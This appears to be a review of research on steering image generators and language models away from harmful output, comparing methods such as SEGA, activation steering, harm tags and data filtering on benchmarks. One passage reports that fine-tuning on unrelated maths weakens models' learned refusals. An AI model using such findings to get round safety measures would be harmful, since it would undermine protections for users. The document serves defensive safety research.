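Brack and colleagues ran the same test on 11 generators, running each one without steering, with Semantic Guidance (SEGA), and with a negative prompt. They tuned SEGA to alter pictures about as much as SLD's strong setting does. The table shows six of the 11. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of pictures flagged, and the last two give the expected maximum inappropriateness, explained below.

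| Generator | No steering | SEGA | Negative prompt | Expected maximum, no steering | Expected maximum, SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38 | 12 | 16 | 97 | 69 |
| AltDiffusion | 34 | 12 | 12 | 91 | 63 |
| MultiFusion | 31 | 4 | 6 | 92 | 41 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 38 | 15 | 19 | 99 | 84 |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 51 | 17 | 29 | 100 | 72 |
| Paella | 55 | 27 | 40 | 100 | 89 |

Both methods reduced flagged pictures on every generator, which is good evidence that the idea doesn't depend on one model. SEGA always did at least as well as negative prompting. Its lead was largest on the two worst generators, Paella and a version of Stable Diffusion called Cutesexyrobutts, which its makers tuned to produce sexualised pictures. Even with SEGA, Paella produced flagged pictures at nearly the rate of MultiFusion without steering.

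The classifiers flagged only 4% of MultiFusion's pictures, so their false-positive rate can't have exceeded about 4% on those pictures and isn't always 9%. Brack and colleagues credit MultiFusion's result to its stronger text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers for the image network. But AltDiffusion, like MultiFusion, combines Stable Diffusion's image network with a new text encoder, and with SEGA it did no better than Stable Diffusion 1.4. So a different encoder isn't enough, and the evidence that a better one helps comes mainly from a single generator.

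The expected maximum shows how unevenly the failures are spread. To compute it, the researchers draw 25 prompts at random, generate ten pictures for each, and record the highest share of flagged pictures from any one prompt. They repeat this many times and average the results. In the original SLD test, the strong setting lowered the expected maximum only from 96% to 72%, although it cut the overall share of flagged pictures by two thirds.

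If every prompt had the same 13% chance of producing a flagged picture, the worst of 25 prompts would produce one about 37% of the time on average. The actual figure is twice that, so the remaining failures must be concentrated in a minority of prompts that steering hardly affects. Someone who uses one of these prompts gets little protection, even if the average failure rate is low.

Steering may work on some of these prompts even though Q16 keeps flagging their harmless pictures. The effect grows with the number of prompts drawn. With 200 prompts at the maximum setting, the expected maximum reached almost 100% for shocking pictures but at most 50% for sexual ones. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this largely to Q16's false positives, so their main results use only 25 prompts.

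### Guidance on newer generators

Brack and colleagues warned that I2P reflects the users of one generator and that its classifiers were not made for AI-generated pictures. Later work supports both warnings. *UnsafeBench* reports that NudeNet performs worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, found I2P's prompts not explicit enough for their main nudity test, so they used another set.

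I2P is still the usual test, and newer open generators still produce many flagged pictures on it without steering. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) reports that Q16 flagged 41% of the pictures from Flux.1 schnell, a fast generator released in 2024. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both classifiers and reports 25% for the slower Flux.1 dev and 46% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

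The original steering methods work less well on newer image generators. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) retested them on 100 prompts for nudity. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the NudeNet score fell from 0.74 to 0.53 with SLD and to 0.30 with a negative prompt. On Flux.1 dev, it fell from 0.36 to 0.27 with SLD and didn't fall with a negative prompt. On I2P prompts, neither method lowered Flux's score, which was 0.148 without steering, 0.151 with SLD and 0.160 with a negative prompt.

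Li, Wang and colleagues argue that large generators embed concepts too deeply for a negative prompt to affect them. Distillation seems a better explanation for the Flux results, because Flux.1 dev has guidance built into its weights, as Ziv and Sharif describe. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a similar architecture but keeps ordinary guidance, and negative prompting worked on it.

Generators that need only a few denoising steps have the same difficulty, because they usually run with guidance switched off. *VSF* (2025) gives an example of forcing guidance onto the four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed in the picture, and the trees behind it came out badly oversaturated.

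### Steering inside the network

Many newer methods avoid the problem by changing the generator's activations instead of its noise estimates. Konovalova and colleagues run Flux on pairs of prompts with and without a concept, such as nudity, and average the differences between the resulting text representations. They subtract this average, called a concept direction, while the model generates an image. They subtract more when the prompt is closer to the concept and when a probe still detects the concept.

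On Flux.1 schnell, steering against all seven I2P categories at once lowered the share of pictures that Q16 flagged from 41% to 14%. The share fell from 36% to 8% for violence and from 51% to 21% for sexual content. Ordinary pictures matched their captions slightly less well, but their FID improved a little. These results are similar to those of SLD's strong setting on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although Flux.1 schnell runs without guidance.

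A test on harmless objects gave weaker results. The same researchers tried to keep glasses and hats out of pictures and counted the failures by hand instead of with a classifier. At the strongest setting they tried, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93% to 52%, and the share with hats fell from 90% to 48%. Small objects may be harder to remove than nudity, but the result is a reason to be cautious about scores that come only from automatic detectors.

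Xue and colleagues also obtained more modest reductions. Their method, SafeDIG, steers the generator with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the generator's internal numbers down into a few active features. The share of pictures flagged fell from 25% to 12% on Flux.1 dev and from 46% to 26% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On Flux, the share of prompts that produced at least one flagged picture in ten attempts fell only from 54% to 38%, so resistant prompts remain a problem.

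Another option is to replace the harmful concept with a chosen alternative. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for turning one concept into another while changing the rest of the representation as little as possible. They used it to turn violence into peace on SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion. A score for violent content fell from 99.6 to 12.5, and to 6.0 at a higher steering strength. The higher strength also changed the pictures more, raising the FID between steered and unsteered pictures from 102 to 135.

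### A safety direction from a language model

All these methods need examples or descriptions of harm for the generator they steer. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested in four steps whether a direction found in a language model would also work in an image generator.

1. They gave a language model 1,000 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, that otherwise describe the same scene. In one pair, a man lies still on a city pavement at night, and in the other version a bloodied corpse lies there. They averaged the model's final representation over the words of each prompt, subtracted unsafe from safe, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The result is the safety direction.
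2. They ran 27,000 harmless texts through both the language model and the generator's text encoder, and fitted a mapping from one set of representations to the other. They tried a rotation, a more flexible linear mapping and a small neural network.
3. They used the mapping to carry the safety direction over to the generator, and rescaled it to suit the size of the numbers there.
4. During generation, they added the direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the representation of every token in the prompt.

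The procedure uses no unsafe examples on the generator's side. Poppi and colleagues took directions from three language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 3.5) and applied them to four image generators. The table shows the results for Llama on the full I2P benchmark, with α = 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures that either classifier flagged, followed by the FID on harmless captions.

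| Direction | Flux.1 schnell | Flux.1 dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 / 29.2 | 28.6 / 34.5 | 38.4 / 31.5 | 30.4 / 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1 / 31.8 | 29.9 / 36.6 | 22.2 / 42.1 | 17.1 / 45.8 |
| Names of the harm categories | 14.9 / 38.5 | 17.9 / 33.0 | 40.7 / 31.4 | 28.3 / 31.5 |
| Found in the generator itself | 8.5 / 35.3 | 9.6 / 43.5 | 16.3 / 34.6 | 9.1 / 42.1 |
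| From Llama, linear mapping | 11.0 / 35.5 | 12.4 / 42.4 | 17.1 / 33.9 | 10.5 / 42.2 |
| From Llama, rotation | 3.8 / 34.4 | 3.5 / 49.1 | 8.7 / 43.1 | 0.2 / 73.5 |

With the linear mapping, Llama's direction suppressed unsafe images almost as well as one that the researchers computed from unsafe prompts in the generator itself, and it reduced image quality by about the same amount. The rotation suppressed more unsafe images but usually reduced quality more too. On Z-Image-Turbo, it lowered the rate of unsafe images to 0.2%, but the FID on harmless captions more than doubled. On Flux.1 schnell, the rotation beat the generator's own direction on both suppression and quality.

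The random directions are a useful check because they did little to Flux but removed over 40% of the flagged pictures on the other two generators, while damaging picture quality. Some of the apparent safety gain on those two may therefore come simply from disrupting the generator. Disruption can't explain all of it, because Llama's direction with the linear mapping removed more flagged pictures than a random direction and did less damage.

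The row for category names is relevant to Brack and colleagues' proposal that an operator can simply name what to avoid. For that row, Poppi and colleagues put the names of six kinds of harm into one text and used the text's representation as the direction. This helped on Flux but had almost no effect on Qwen-Image or Z-Image-Turbo. The method differs from SLD, which compares noise estimates, but the result suggests that pairs of contrasting examples locate a concept more reliably than its name does.

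Poppi and colleagues apply the direction to the generators' text encoders, which are language models themselves, and leave the image networks unchanged. They take their results as evidence that different models share a representation of safety. The experiment shows that different language models represent harmful descriptions in similar ways, but it doesn't show that an image network represents violence as Llama does.

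The method also works on video. Poppi and colleagues tested Wan2.2, a video generator, on 286 prompts for pornography, violence and similar content, and ran the classifiers on four frames of each video. With Llama's direction and the rotation, the flagged share was about 75% at α = −3 and about 7% at α = 5. This difference overstates the protection because a negative α steers toward harm, so 75% isn't the rate without steering.

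### Comparisons with erasure

Concept erasure is the main alternative to these methods. Two 2026 papers report how many nude body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 come from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), and those for Flux come from Konovalova and colleagues. The bottom row shows each paper's own method, which steers the model during generation without changing its weights.

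| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux.1 schnell | Flux.1 dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 751 | 612 | 605 |
| Gandikota and colleagues' erasure | 55 | 426 | 506 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 165 | 364 | 173 |
| EraseAnything | – | 408 | 199 |
| The paper's own steering | 25 | 105 | 152 |

Unified Concept Editing erases concepts by calculating the new weights directly instead of training them. EraseAnything is a later method for Flux-like generators. Steering has the lowest count in every column, by a large margin on Flux.1 schnell but a small one on Flux.1 dev. Gandikota and colleagues' method, which removed 93% of detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4, seems to do little on Flux.

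That last result depends heavily on who runs the test. On Flux.1 dev with I2P prompts, Li, Wang and colleagues found that the same erasure method cut nudity by 56%, while the table above shows a cut of 16%. Xue and colleagues found that it reduced flagged pictures in the sexual category by only 7%. The three groups measured slightly different things, but that hardly explains so wide a range. Older methods have no standard settings for newer generators, so each group had to adapt them, and each was also presenting its own steering method. The repeated finding that steering outperforms older methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

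Erasure can also be adapted to newer generators that make a picture in only a few steps. Ziv and Sharif found that these generators are often less safe than the slower ones they are distilled from, and that existing erasure methods work much less well on them. They attribute the weaker erasure partly to the generators' built-in guidance, which distorts the concept direction that erasure uses as its training signal. They designed an erasure method, DICE, around the way developers distil these generators. On Flux.1 schnell, DICE lowered the rate of unsafe pictures to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier erasure methods they tested.

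## How do language models steer away from harmful text?

Steering has to act before a language model picks each token, because the model normally can't revise what it has already written. If it writes an insult, the insult becomes part of the text that it then continues. An image generator works on the whole picture at every step, so steering can still correct a problem that began earlier. A developer can also prepare a language model for steering during training, by teaching it to signal when a text is becoming harmful.

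### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues built their method, self-debiasing, on the model's probabilities. The method runs the model twice on the same unfinished text. The first run is ordinary. For the second, the method puts a sentence in front of the text announcing that it contains, for instance, threats or hateful language. If a token becomes likelier after this prefix, the model associates it with the unwanted trait. For each token, the method computes:

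difference = p(token) − p(token after the prefix)

If the difference is zero or positive, the method leaves the token's probability unchanged. If it is negative, the method multiplies the probability by e^(λ × difference), where the decay constant λ sets the strength of the reduction. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Take λ = 10 and two possible next words:

| | Ordinary probability | After the prefix | Difference | Factor | Result |
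|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Neutral word | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |

The insult's probability falls almost to zero. If the method changes no other word's probability, the probabilities now sum to 0.81, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the neutral word's probability to 0.37. To cover several traits, the operator runs the model one extra time for each trait's description and uses the most negative difference for each token.

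As in negative prompting, the operator describes the harm instead of forbidding it, and the calculation steers the model away from what is described. Self-debiasing is even closer to Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), because both act only where the description of harm raises the model's estimate. This test suits language models better, because a higher probability always means that a word is likelier, whereas a higher noise estimate can mean either more or less of a concept. SLD therefore misses some elements.

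Self-debiasing has a different weakness, which comes from subtracting probabilities instead of dividing them. If a rare slur has a probability of 0.001 and the prefix raises it to 0.01, the difference is −0.009. The slur then keeps 91% of its original probability with λ = 10, and 41% even with λ = 100. The method is therefore much better at removing an obvious next word than many unlikely ones, although sampling from only the most likely words may exclude the rare ones anyway. It also lowers the probability of every word that the prefix makes more likely, including harmless words that are common in abusive text.

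Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the largest GPT-2 model, using prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The method uses only the model's own associations and a sentence describing each undesirable trait. Without steering, Perspective API flagged 39.4% of the continuations, averaged over six traits. The average fell to 28.8% with a steering strength of λ = 10 and to 17.6% with λ = 100, though the stronger setting made the text somewhat less fluent. Some failures were to be expected, because the model didn't always recognise these traits.

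### Finding a toxic direction

Unlike self-debiasing, activation steering requires access to the model's internal workings, because it changes the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another as the model generates text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers, called activations or a state, for each token.

In an early study, *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) looked for toxicity in such states without generating any text. They used a classifier to find the words that made a sentence toxic, then masked these words one at a time until the classifier estimated the probability of toxicity at below 25%. In "But hillary's a liar", for example, they masked "liar". They ran both versions of each sentence through BERT, subtracted one representation from the other, and looked for the few directions that best explained the differences.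 After they removed those directions, classifiers found almost no toxicity in the representations.

Wang and colleagues deliberately left out text generation, because they could not have told whether the removal or the generation step had made the text less harmful. Later researchers tested whether a model writes differently after such a removal.

Most later methods find the direction in a simpler way. The researcher runs a set of toxic texts and a set of harmless texts through the model, averages the states for each set, and subtracts:

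s = mean(toxic) − mean(harmless)

Gaintseva and colleagues set out the usual ways of using this direction. One is to subtract a fixed multiple of it from every state h, which gives h − αs. Another, called projection, measures how far each state lies along the direction and removes exactly that much. If s has length 1, the formula is:

steered state = h − β × (h · s) × s

The product h · s comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Setting β = 1 removes the concept, while β = 2 reverses it, moving a toxic state to the same distance from neutral on the other side.

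Real states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the state be (2.0, 1.0) and the toxic direction (0.6, 0.8). The state's position along the direction is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0. Suppose also that the model uses only the first coordinate to detect an unrelated concept, such as whether the text is about sport.

| | Steered state | Position along the toxic direction | Unrelated concept |
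|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Subtraction, α = 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Projection, β = 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Reversal, β = 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2.0 | −0.4 |

Projection removes the toxicity completely but also removes more than half of the unrelated concept. This entanglement happens because the toxic direction points partly along the first coordinate. If the direction were (0, 1), projection would leave the unrelated concept at 2.0.

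The example also helps explain why researchers disagree about which operation to use. Subtraction shifts every state by the same amount, so it also changes text that was already harmless. Projection leaves a state unchanged if its position along the direction is zero. But a harmless state may have a negative position, such as −1, and projection moves it to zero, closer to the toxic states.

### Which change is the smallest?

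*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proposes moving a model's internal states for toxic text to where its states for harmless text are, while leaving the harmless ones in place. It argues against erasing the distinction between the two, because a model that can't tell them apart has no basis for favoring harmless text and might even write toxic text more often.

One way to steer a model away from toxic text is to change its toxic states as little as possible while making them hard for a linear probe to separate from harmless ones. A theorem shows that no linear probe can do better than chance at separating two groups of states with the same average. The task is then to move the toxic average to the harmless average while keeping the average squared distance of the moves as small as possible. The best way to do this is to move every toxic state by the same amount,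 mean(harmless) − mean(toxic). The average squared distance equals the square of the average move plus the spread of the individual moves around it. Since the average move is fixed, the total is smallest when the spread is zero. Researchers had already used the difference between averages because it seemed to work, and this argument shows that it is the best choice for this particular goal.

Steering requires deciding which states count as toxic while the model is still writing. Singh and colleagues steered a state only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. They also derived a second method that matches the spread of the two groups as well as their averages.

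Singh and colleagues tested both methods on the large version of GPT-2, sampling 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The toxicity probability, based on Perspective API's scores, fell from 0.25 to 0.16 when they matched only the averages, and to 0.09 when they also matched the spread. The text also became less fluent as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a second language model predicts the text less accurately. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first method and to 30.7 with the second. Some older methods had reached toxicity probabilities of 0.02 to 0.06, but they needed extra training or extra computation during generation. The results may have been weaker because Singh and colleagues computed the averages from complete sentences but steered after every token.

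Gaintseva and colleagues view projection more favourably, proving that it is the smallest change that removes all linear trace of a concept when the model's states average zero and vary equally in every direction. The states of real models don't meet these conditions, so the general formula corrects for this by giving less weight to coordinates that vary widely.

In the example, suppose that the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, with averages of zero and no correlation. The amount to remove along the toxic direction is then:

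(0.6 × 2.0 / 4 + 0.8 × 1.0 / 1) / (0.6² / 4 + 0.8² / 1) = 1.1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.5

Plain projection removes 2.0. The corrected version leaves the state at about (1.1, −0.2), so the unrelated concept keeps 1.1 instead of 0.8. The correction reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because the toxic direction still points partly along the first coordinate.

The paper that introduced MidSteer compared it with plain steering on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The prompts were toxic, and the goal was to turn toxicity into helpfulness. The average toxicity score was 0.371 without steering. Plain steering left it at 0.369 at a strength of 3 and raised it to 0.380 at a strength of 5, where it also reduced a score for preserving unrelated concepts from 8.5 to 3.1. MidSteer lowered toxicity to 0.281 without affecting the preservation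 score or the model's helpfulness.

The formula makes such a failure less surprising. Plain steering with β = 5 would move the state (2.0, 1.0) to (−4.0, −7.0), probably far from anything the model computes in normal use. It would also push a harmless state on the far side of zero far onto the toxic side, because the formula reverses both sides. MidSteer maps one concept onto the other without requiring the reverse, but its best result reduced average toxicity by only about a quarter, on a model from 2023.

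### Several kinds of toxicity

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, argue that the difference between toxic and harmless text varies with context, because a model's states form clusters that depend on the context. Steering along a single direction treats that difference as the same for all toxic text.

Suppose that insults lie around (2, 0), threats around (0, 2), and harmless text around (0, 0). With equal numbers of insults and threats, the toxic average is (1, 1), so the usual method subtracts (1, 1), which moves insults to (1, −1) and threats to (−1, 1). The toxic average now matches the harmless average of (0, 0), but neither the insults nor the threats have reached the harmless text.

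Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, groups toxic and harmless states into clusters. It pairs toxic clusters with harmless ones so that the total distance between them is small, and a cluster can belong to several pairs. For each pair, it stores the shift from the toxic centre to the harmless one. During generation, it compares the current state with the toxic centres and applies a blend of these shifts, weighted toward the nearest clusters. In the invented example, an insult would move toward (0, 0) mainly along the first coordinate, and a threat mainly along the second.

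They tested CHaRS on three open models from 2024 with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence beginnings that may lead a model to write toxic text. They compared it with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that learns one mapping for all toxic states. They measured how many continuations were toxic, once with a classifier and once with a language model. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

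| Model | Steering | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by language model | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 2.9% | 10.8% | 53.0 |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.7% | 4.6% | 51.8 |
| | CHaRS | 0.5% | 3.6% | 50.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.8% | 14.6% | 65.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.9% | 7.7% | 64.6 |
| | CHaRS | 1.2% | 4.8% | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 3.4% | 10.3% | 74.3 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.8% | 6.1% | 73.7 |
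| | CHaRS | 1.0% | 5.0% | 73.4 |

CHaRS removed between half and five sixths of the toxic continuations, depending on the model and the judge. The single mapping had already achieved most of this reduction, so the clusters improved a method that already worked fairly well. General knowledge scores fell by about one point on the two larger models and more than two points on Gemma, although Abdullaev and colleagues describe general ability as unharmed.

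The two judges' estimates of how much text was toxic without steering differ by a factor of three or more. Both rank the methods in the same order, which makes the comparison credible, but a figure such as "about 1% of continuations are toxic" depends heavily on the judge. The language model judge still labeled 4.8% of the steered Llama continuations toxic, the same percentage that the classifier labeled toxic without steering.

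### When to steer

Many later methods follow Singh and colleagues' rule of steering only the states that look toxic. Constant steering also alters harmless text, such as a recipe, where it can only do damage. *GAPS* (2026) compares constant steering with methods that decide at each token whether to intervene. At equal toxicity, the selective methods produced more fluent text on both models tested. GAPS's own method makes the decision separately for each coordinate of the state. On Gemma 3 4B, this preserved clearly more general knowledge than the other methods at equal toxicity. On the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, all the methods did about equally well on that measure, so the benefit of finer control may depend on the model.

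Selective steering uses the model's concept of toxicity both to detect toxic text and to correct it. It leaves harmless text alone only as long as the detection works. If the model doesn't represent a veiled insult as toxic, a selective method won't intervene, whereas constant steering might still have some effect.

### Does the signal have to come from the model?

All the methods so far get their signal from the model they steer, although most also need labelled examples. Other methods use a separate program to judge the text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several methods of both kinds on the large version of GPT-2. They used the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably lead models to toxic text, and generated three continuations of each. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective API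 rated at least one continuation as toxic.

| Method | Source of the signal | Prompts with toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| Toxification Reversal | The model's activations | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| DeStein | The model's activations | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| RAD, medium strength | A separate reward model | 6.6% | 6.3 |
| RAD, high strength | A separate reward model | 4.6% | 7.2 |
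| TIDE | Perspective API | 0.3% | 5.5 |

Toxification Reversal applies the idea of self-debiasing to the model's activations. It finds a toxic direction by comparing activations under a prefix that invites toxic text with those under a harmless one. DeStein, which also finds its direction by contrasting toxic with harmless text, cut the share of prompts with toxic output by 90% but doubled perplexity. The reduction is strong evidence that a model's own representation of toxicity can control what it writes. RAD, which uses a separately trained model to score possible continuations, achieved nearly the same reduction with a smaller loss of fluency.

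TIDE is Saglam and Kalogerias's own method. It makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, measures how they affect Perspective API's score for the continuation, and moves the prompt in the direction that lowers the score. It stops when the score drops below 0.5, the table's threshold for a toxic continuation, so its 0.3% is largely a result of the design. A second classifier confirmed that TIDE produced less toxic text than the other methods at similar fluency, so it wasn't merely exploiting Perspective API's errors. TIDE can take up to nine seconds per prompt, compared with about one second for RAD.

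These results count against a strong reading of Brack and colleagues' proposal. A model's own concepts are enough to make toxic text much rarer, but a good separate model that scores toxicity seems to give a better balance between safety and fluency when one is available. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Saglam and Kalogerias tried several strengths for RAD but used the default settings for DeStein. The model's own concepts are still attractive when nobody has built a classifier for the harm in question, and self-debiasing needs only a sentence describing that harm.

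Telling the model to avoid toxic text takes much less effort than steering it. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), which develops a newer form of activation steering, uses such an instruction as a baseline. It tests a range of instructions, from a single sentence to a set of strict rules, and keeps the one that gives the least toxic text while remaining coherent. Steering has to beat an instruction of that quality to be worth the extra effort, at least for models that follow instructions well. Most of the comparisons above use an unsteered model that received no such instruction, which can make steering look more useful than it is.

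### Teaching the model a harm tag

Activation steering depends on how cleanly a model separates toxic from harmless text, and a developer can train the model to separate them better. *CausalDetox* (2026) does this by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little further). In a plot of one of the components that the method steers in Llama 3 8B, toxic and harmless inputs lie further apart after fine-tuning.

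Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, intervene during pretraining, the first and largest training run. They score the training text for harm and insert a special token, a harm tag, at random positions in the passages they class as unsafe. The tag marks potentially unsafe content. It makes up about 5% of an unsafe passage and never appears in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. After training, the probability it gives to the tag indicates whether the text it is processing is harmful.

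The insertion rate, about one position in twenty in unsafe text, gives a rough way to read that probability. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would give the tag a probability of about 5% when the passage was certain to be unsafe, and about 2.5% when safe and unsafe were equally likely. The tag therefore works like a probe that the developer has built into the model, except that the result is part of the model's normal output.

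To use the tag, Maini and colleagues modify beam search, a standard way of generating text that keeps several unfinished versions in play at once. Their version, Safe Beam Search, repeats four steps:

1. Extend each unfinished text with several of its likeliest next tokens.
2. For every extended text, compute the probability that the harm tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the texts with the highest tag probabilities.
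4. From the rest, keep the texts that the model considers likeliest overall.

Suppose that the search keeps two texts at a time and has just produced four candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Ordinary beam search would keep A and B. Safe Beam Search discards A and C because of their tag probabilities and continues with B and D. It only checks how likely the tag would be and never adds it to the text.

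The rule ranks the candidates against one another, regardless of their actual level of risk. The search therefore keeps two of the four even when all are harmful, and when all are harmless it still discards two and may needlessly lose the best one. A fixed limit on the tag's probability would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the limit.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they fulfilled harmful requests. Ordinary safety training brought the rate close to zero for all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken a model's learned refusals even though the problems are unrelated to safety. The model that had seen the tags in pretraining then fulfilled about 8% of the harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had seen them only during later instruction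 tuning.

The difference probably overstates the effect of the timing. The second model had gone through standard pretraining, while the first seems to have also received other safety material, such as rewritten versions of harmful web pages and examples of refusals. A fairer comparison comes from another of their experiments, in which the rate after the mathematics training was 20% with the additional material but no tags. The tags, and the search that uses them, would then account for a reduction from 20% to about 8%, which is still substantial. Maini and colleagues also found that tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%.

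The side effects appear to be small. The models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper is inconsistent about needless refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects found none.

Harm tags build on conditional pretraining, which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues introduced in 2023. They marked training text by its score on a measure of human preferences, so that people could prompt the finished model for higher-scoring text. Maini and colleagues report that in models with around 100 million parameters, conditional pretraining led to less toxic text than fine-tuning did. In both methods, the model learns from good and bad text and learns to tell them apart.

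Harm tags lack the flexibility that Brack and colleagues valued. The programs that scored the training data determine what a tag means, so changing its meaning would require new scores and a new pretraining run. Only developers who train their own models can use the method, and they have to leave some harmful text in the data because the model learns what the tag means from the text around it.

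## Must a model see harmful content to learn to avoid it?

Steering an image generator, like using harm tags, may depend on harmful material in the training data. Brack and colleagues argue that a model trained on inappropriate content is "better equipped" to distinguish it from appropriate material, and so generates safer images. If they are right, filtering this content out of the data removes some of the knowledge used for steering.

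### Filtered and unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion

Their results allow a test, because three of the 11 generators they compared are versions of Stable Diffusion trained with different amounts of filtering. Version 1.5 was trained on unfiltered pictures. The developers filtered out pictures showing nudity or sexual acts for version 2.0, then relaxed that filter for version 2.1. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged in the sexual category of the I2P benchmark.

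| Version | Training pictures | No steering | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Unfiltered | 29 | 8 | 5 |
| 2.0 | Strictly filtered | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.1 | Less strictly filtered | 22 | 5 | 3 |

Version 1.5 didn't benefit most from steering, although it should have if exposure made steering more effective. SEGA removed 83% of the flagged pictures on versions 1.5 and 2.0 and 86% on version 2.1, which are effectively equal since the published figures are rounded. Across all seven categories of harm, SEGA left 11% of pictures flagged on versions 1.5 and 2.0, and 9% on version 2.1.

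Brack and colleagues instead emphasise that filtering alone lowered the rate only from 29% to 23%, whereas steering the unfiltered version lowered it to 5%. This is good evidence that steering lowers the rate more than this particular filter does. But it doesn't show that the unfiltered pictures helped, and the lowest rate in the table came from a version that used both filtering and steering.

The table can't settle the question, though, because the text encoder in the filtered versions could still represent nudity. It was trained on a separate collection, without the filter used on the image network's training pictures. The 2.x versions also use a different text encoder from version 1.5, which may have affected the results in either direction.

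SEGA steers a model away from harmful content by subtracting e(harm) − e(none), the difference that naming the harm makes to the model's estimate. If a model had not learned what "nudity" means, that difference would be close to zero and the subtraction would have little effect. Such a model couldn't draw nudity on request either, so it would have little need for steering. The problem arises when a generator can still produce a harmful picture from an indirect prompt but no longer connects that picture with the word an operator uses to steer.

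*No Safe Dose* (2026) shows that removing every unsafe picture from the training data doesn't make an image generator safe. The rate of unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe training pictures, but even with none in the data, a generator that used SafeCLIP, a text encoder altered to respond less to unsafe content, produced unsafe pictures 9.6% of the time. In a check with real training pictures instead of synthetic ones, the rate without any unsafe pictures was 23.1%. Changing the encoder lowers the rate of unsafe output that remains when the data has no unsafe pictures, so part of the problem comes from what the encoder has learned. The image network may also be able to assemble an unsafe picture from harmless parts.

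Filtering helped in these experiments and had no systematic effect on picture quality, which weakens Brack and colleagues' objection that filtering may damage a model's other abilities. But further training on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output for every generator tested, by 8.7 percentage points with one of the encoders. *No Safe Dose* therefore treats filtering as a first step whose benefit later training can reduce. For image generators, the evidence favours using filtering and steering together, and gives no sign that moderate filtering makes steering worse.

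### Adding toxic text on purpose

The best evidence for Brack and colleagues' claim comes from language models. Earlier researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes a model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this loss matters when a developer later tries to steer the model. They suspected that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity badly, so steering it away from toxicity causes other damage.

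**A measure of entanglement.** Li and colleagues give each feature, meaning anything the model represents, a direction v of length 1. They define a feature's entanglement by its closest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| among all other features j

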